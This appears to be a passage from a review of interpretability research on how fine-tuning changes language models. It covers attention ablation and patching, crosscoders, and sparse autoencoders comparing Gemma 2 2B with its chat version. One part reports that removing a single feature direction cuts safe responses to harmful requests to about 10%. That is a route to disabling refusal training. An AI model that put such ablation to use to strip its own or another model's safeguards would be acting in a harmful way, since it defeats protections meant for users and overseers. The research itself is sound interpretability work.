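Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, tested an attention statistic with two interventions. They trained small transformers on invented profiles of people, with rules such as "if the name is Bob, the job is builder". For one group of models, 40% of the profiles broke the rules throughout pretraining; for the other, the share rose from 5% to 80%. The total amount of rule-breaking data was the same for both groups. They then fine-tuned both groups on profiles that followed the rules.

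After fine-tuning, models from the rising group followed the rules more reliably in direct tests. At the point where the model had to name the job, their first layer also attended more to the token that triggered the rule, such as "Bob". Bruijns and colleagues tested whether this attention mattered in two ways:

- They set the attention weight on the trigger token to zero and renormalised the other weights. In the first layer, this made both groups break the rules more often, and the effect was larger in the rising group.
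- They took the first layer's attention output from a sentence with a trigger and put it into a sentence without one. This made the job required by the rule much more likely, again with a larger effect in the rising group.

Removing the weight shows that the models need this attention to follow the rule. Patching shows that the first layer's attention output is enough to trigger the rule, although that output also carries information about other tokens. The difference between the groups is harder to interpret because removing a larger weight is a larger intervention. Removing the same amount of attention in both groups would make the comparison fairer. The study compares two ways of pretraining, but the same steps would work for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

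Another experiment in the paper suggests that fine-tuning tends to build on whatever route pretraining created. Two-layer models learned to copy either the first or last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. Bruijns and colleagues then trained them to refuse one of the two tasks. In models that had learned both tasks together, patching the input to the second layer's keys was enough to trigger a refusal, and patching its MLP had no effect. In models that had learned mostly one task first, the keys, values and MLP all contributed.

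The same fine-tuning can therefore act mainly through attention in one model and partly through MLPs in another. A result about where refusal training acts in one backbone may not apply to one with a different training history.

### Comparing features instead of heads

The experiments so far test which heads or weights account for a change. Researchers can also study what information has changed by using sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few active "features" at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Training sparse autoencoders on large models takes a lot of compute, but they can reveal changes in content that attention statistics don't show.

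A crosscoder learns one set of features for two models and shows how strongly each model represents each feature. Dumas and colleagues trained one on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and found thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most were artefacts of the training penalty on total feature activation. This penalty can push a weak feature to exactly zero in one model, or split a shared feature into two that each seem to belong to a single model. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features removed the false ones. Some of the remaining features detected harmful requests and false statements.

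An autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' vectors captured the difference in their behaviour better than the crosscoder did. Dumas and colleagues added the autoencoder's reconstruction of the difference to the backbone's vectors in one layer and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This removed 88% of the gap between the outputs produced from the backbone's vectors and from the chat model's own, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's reconstruction. But adding only the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also removed 60%, so the crosscoder's two percentages don't add up to 100 either.

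Feature comparisons, like circuit studies, can examine whether a fine-tuned model uses old or new machinery. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders only on backbones. The autoencoders could still rebuild the vectors of chat models, though they left 7% to 9% more of the variation unexplained. Most of that loss came from changing the text from web pages to conversations, and only 2% to 3% from changing the model.

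Fine-tuning had changed when the features became active. In Gemma 2 2B's chat version, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only 5 of them were also among the backbone's top 64. They combined the chat model's 64 features into a single direction. Removing that direction from the chat model's vectors reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from nearly 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the backbone's top features reduced it only to about 70%. This is good evidence that refusal in this model makes new use of features the backbone already had. It doesn't show which weights caused the change, or whether attention heads or MLPs now activate those features.
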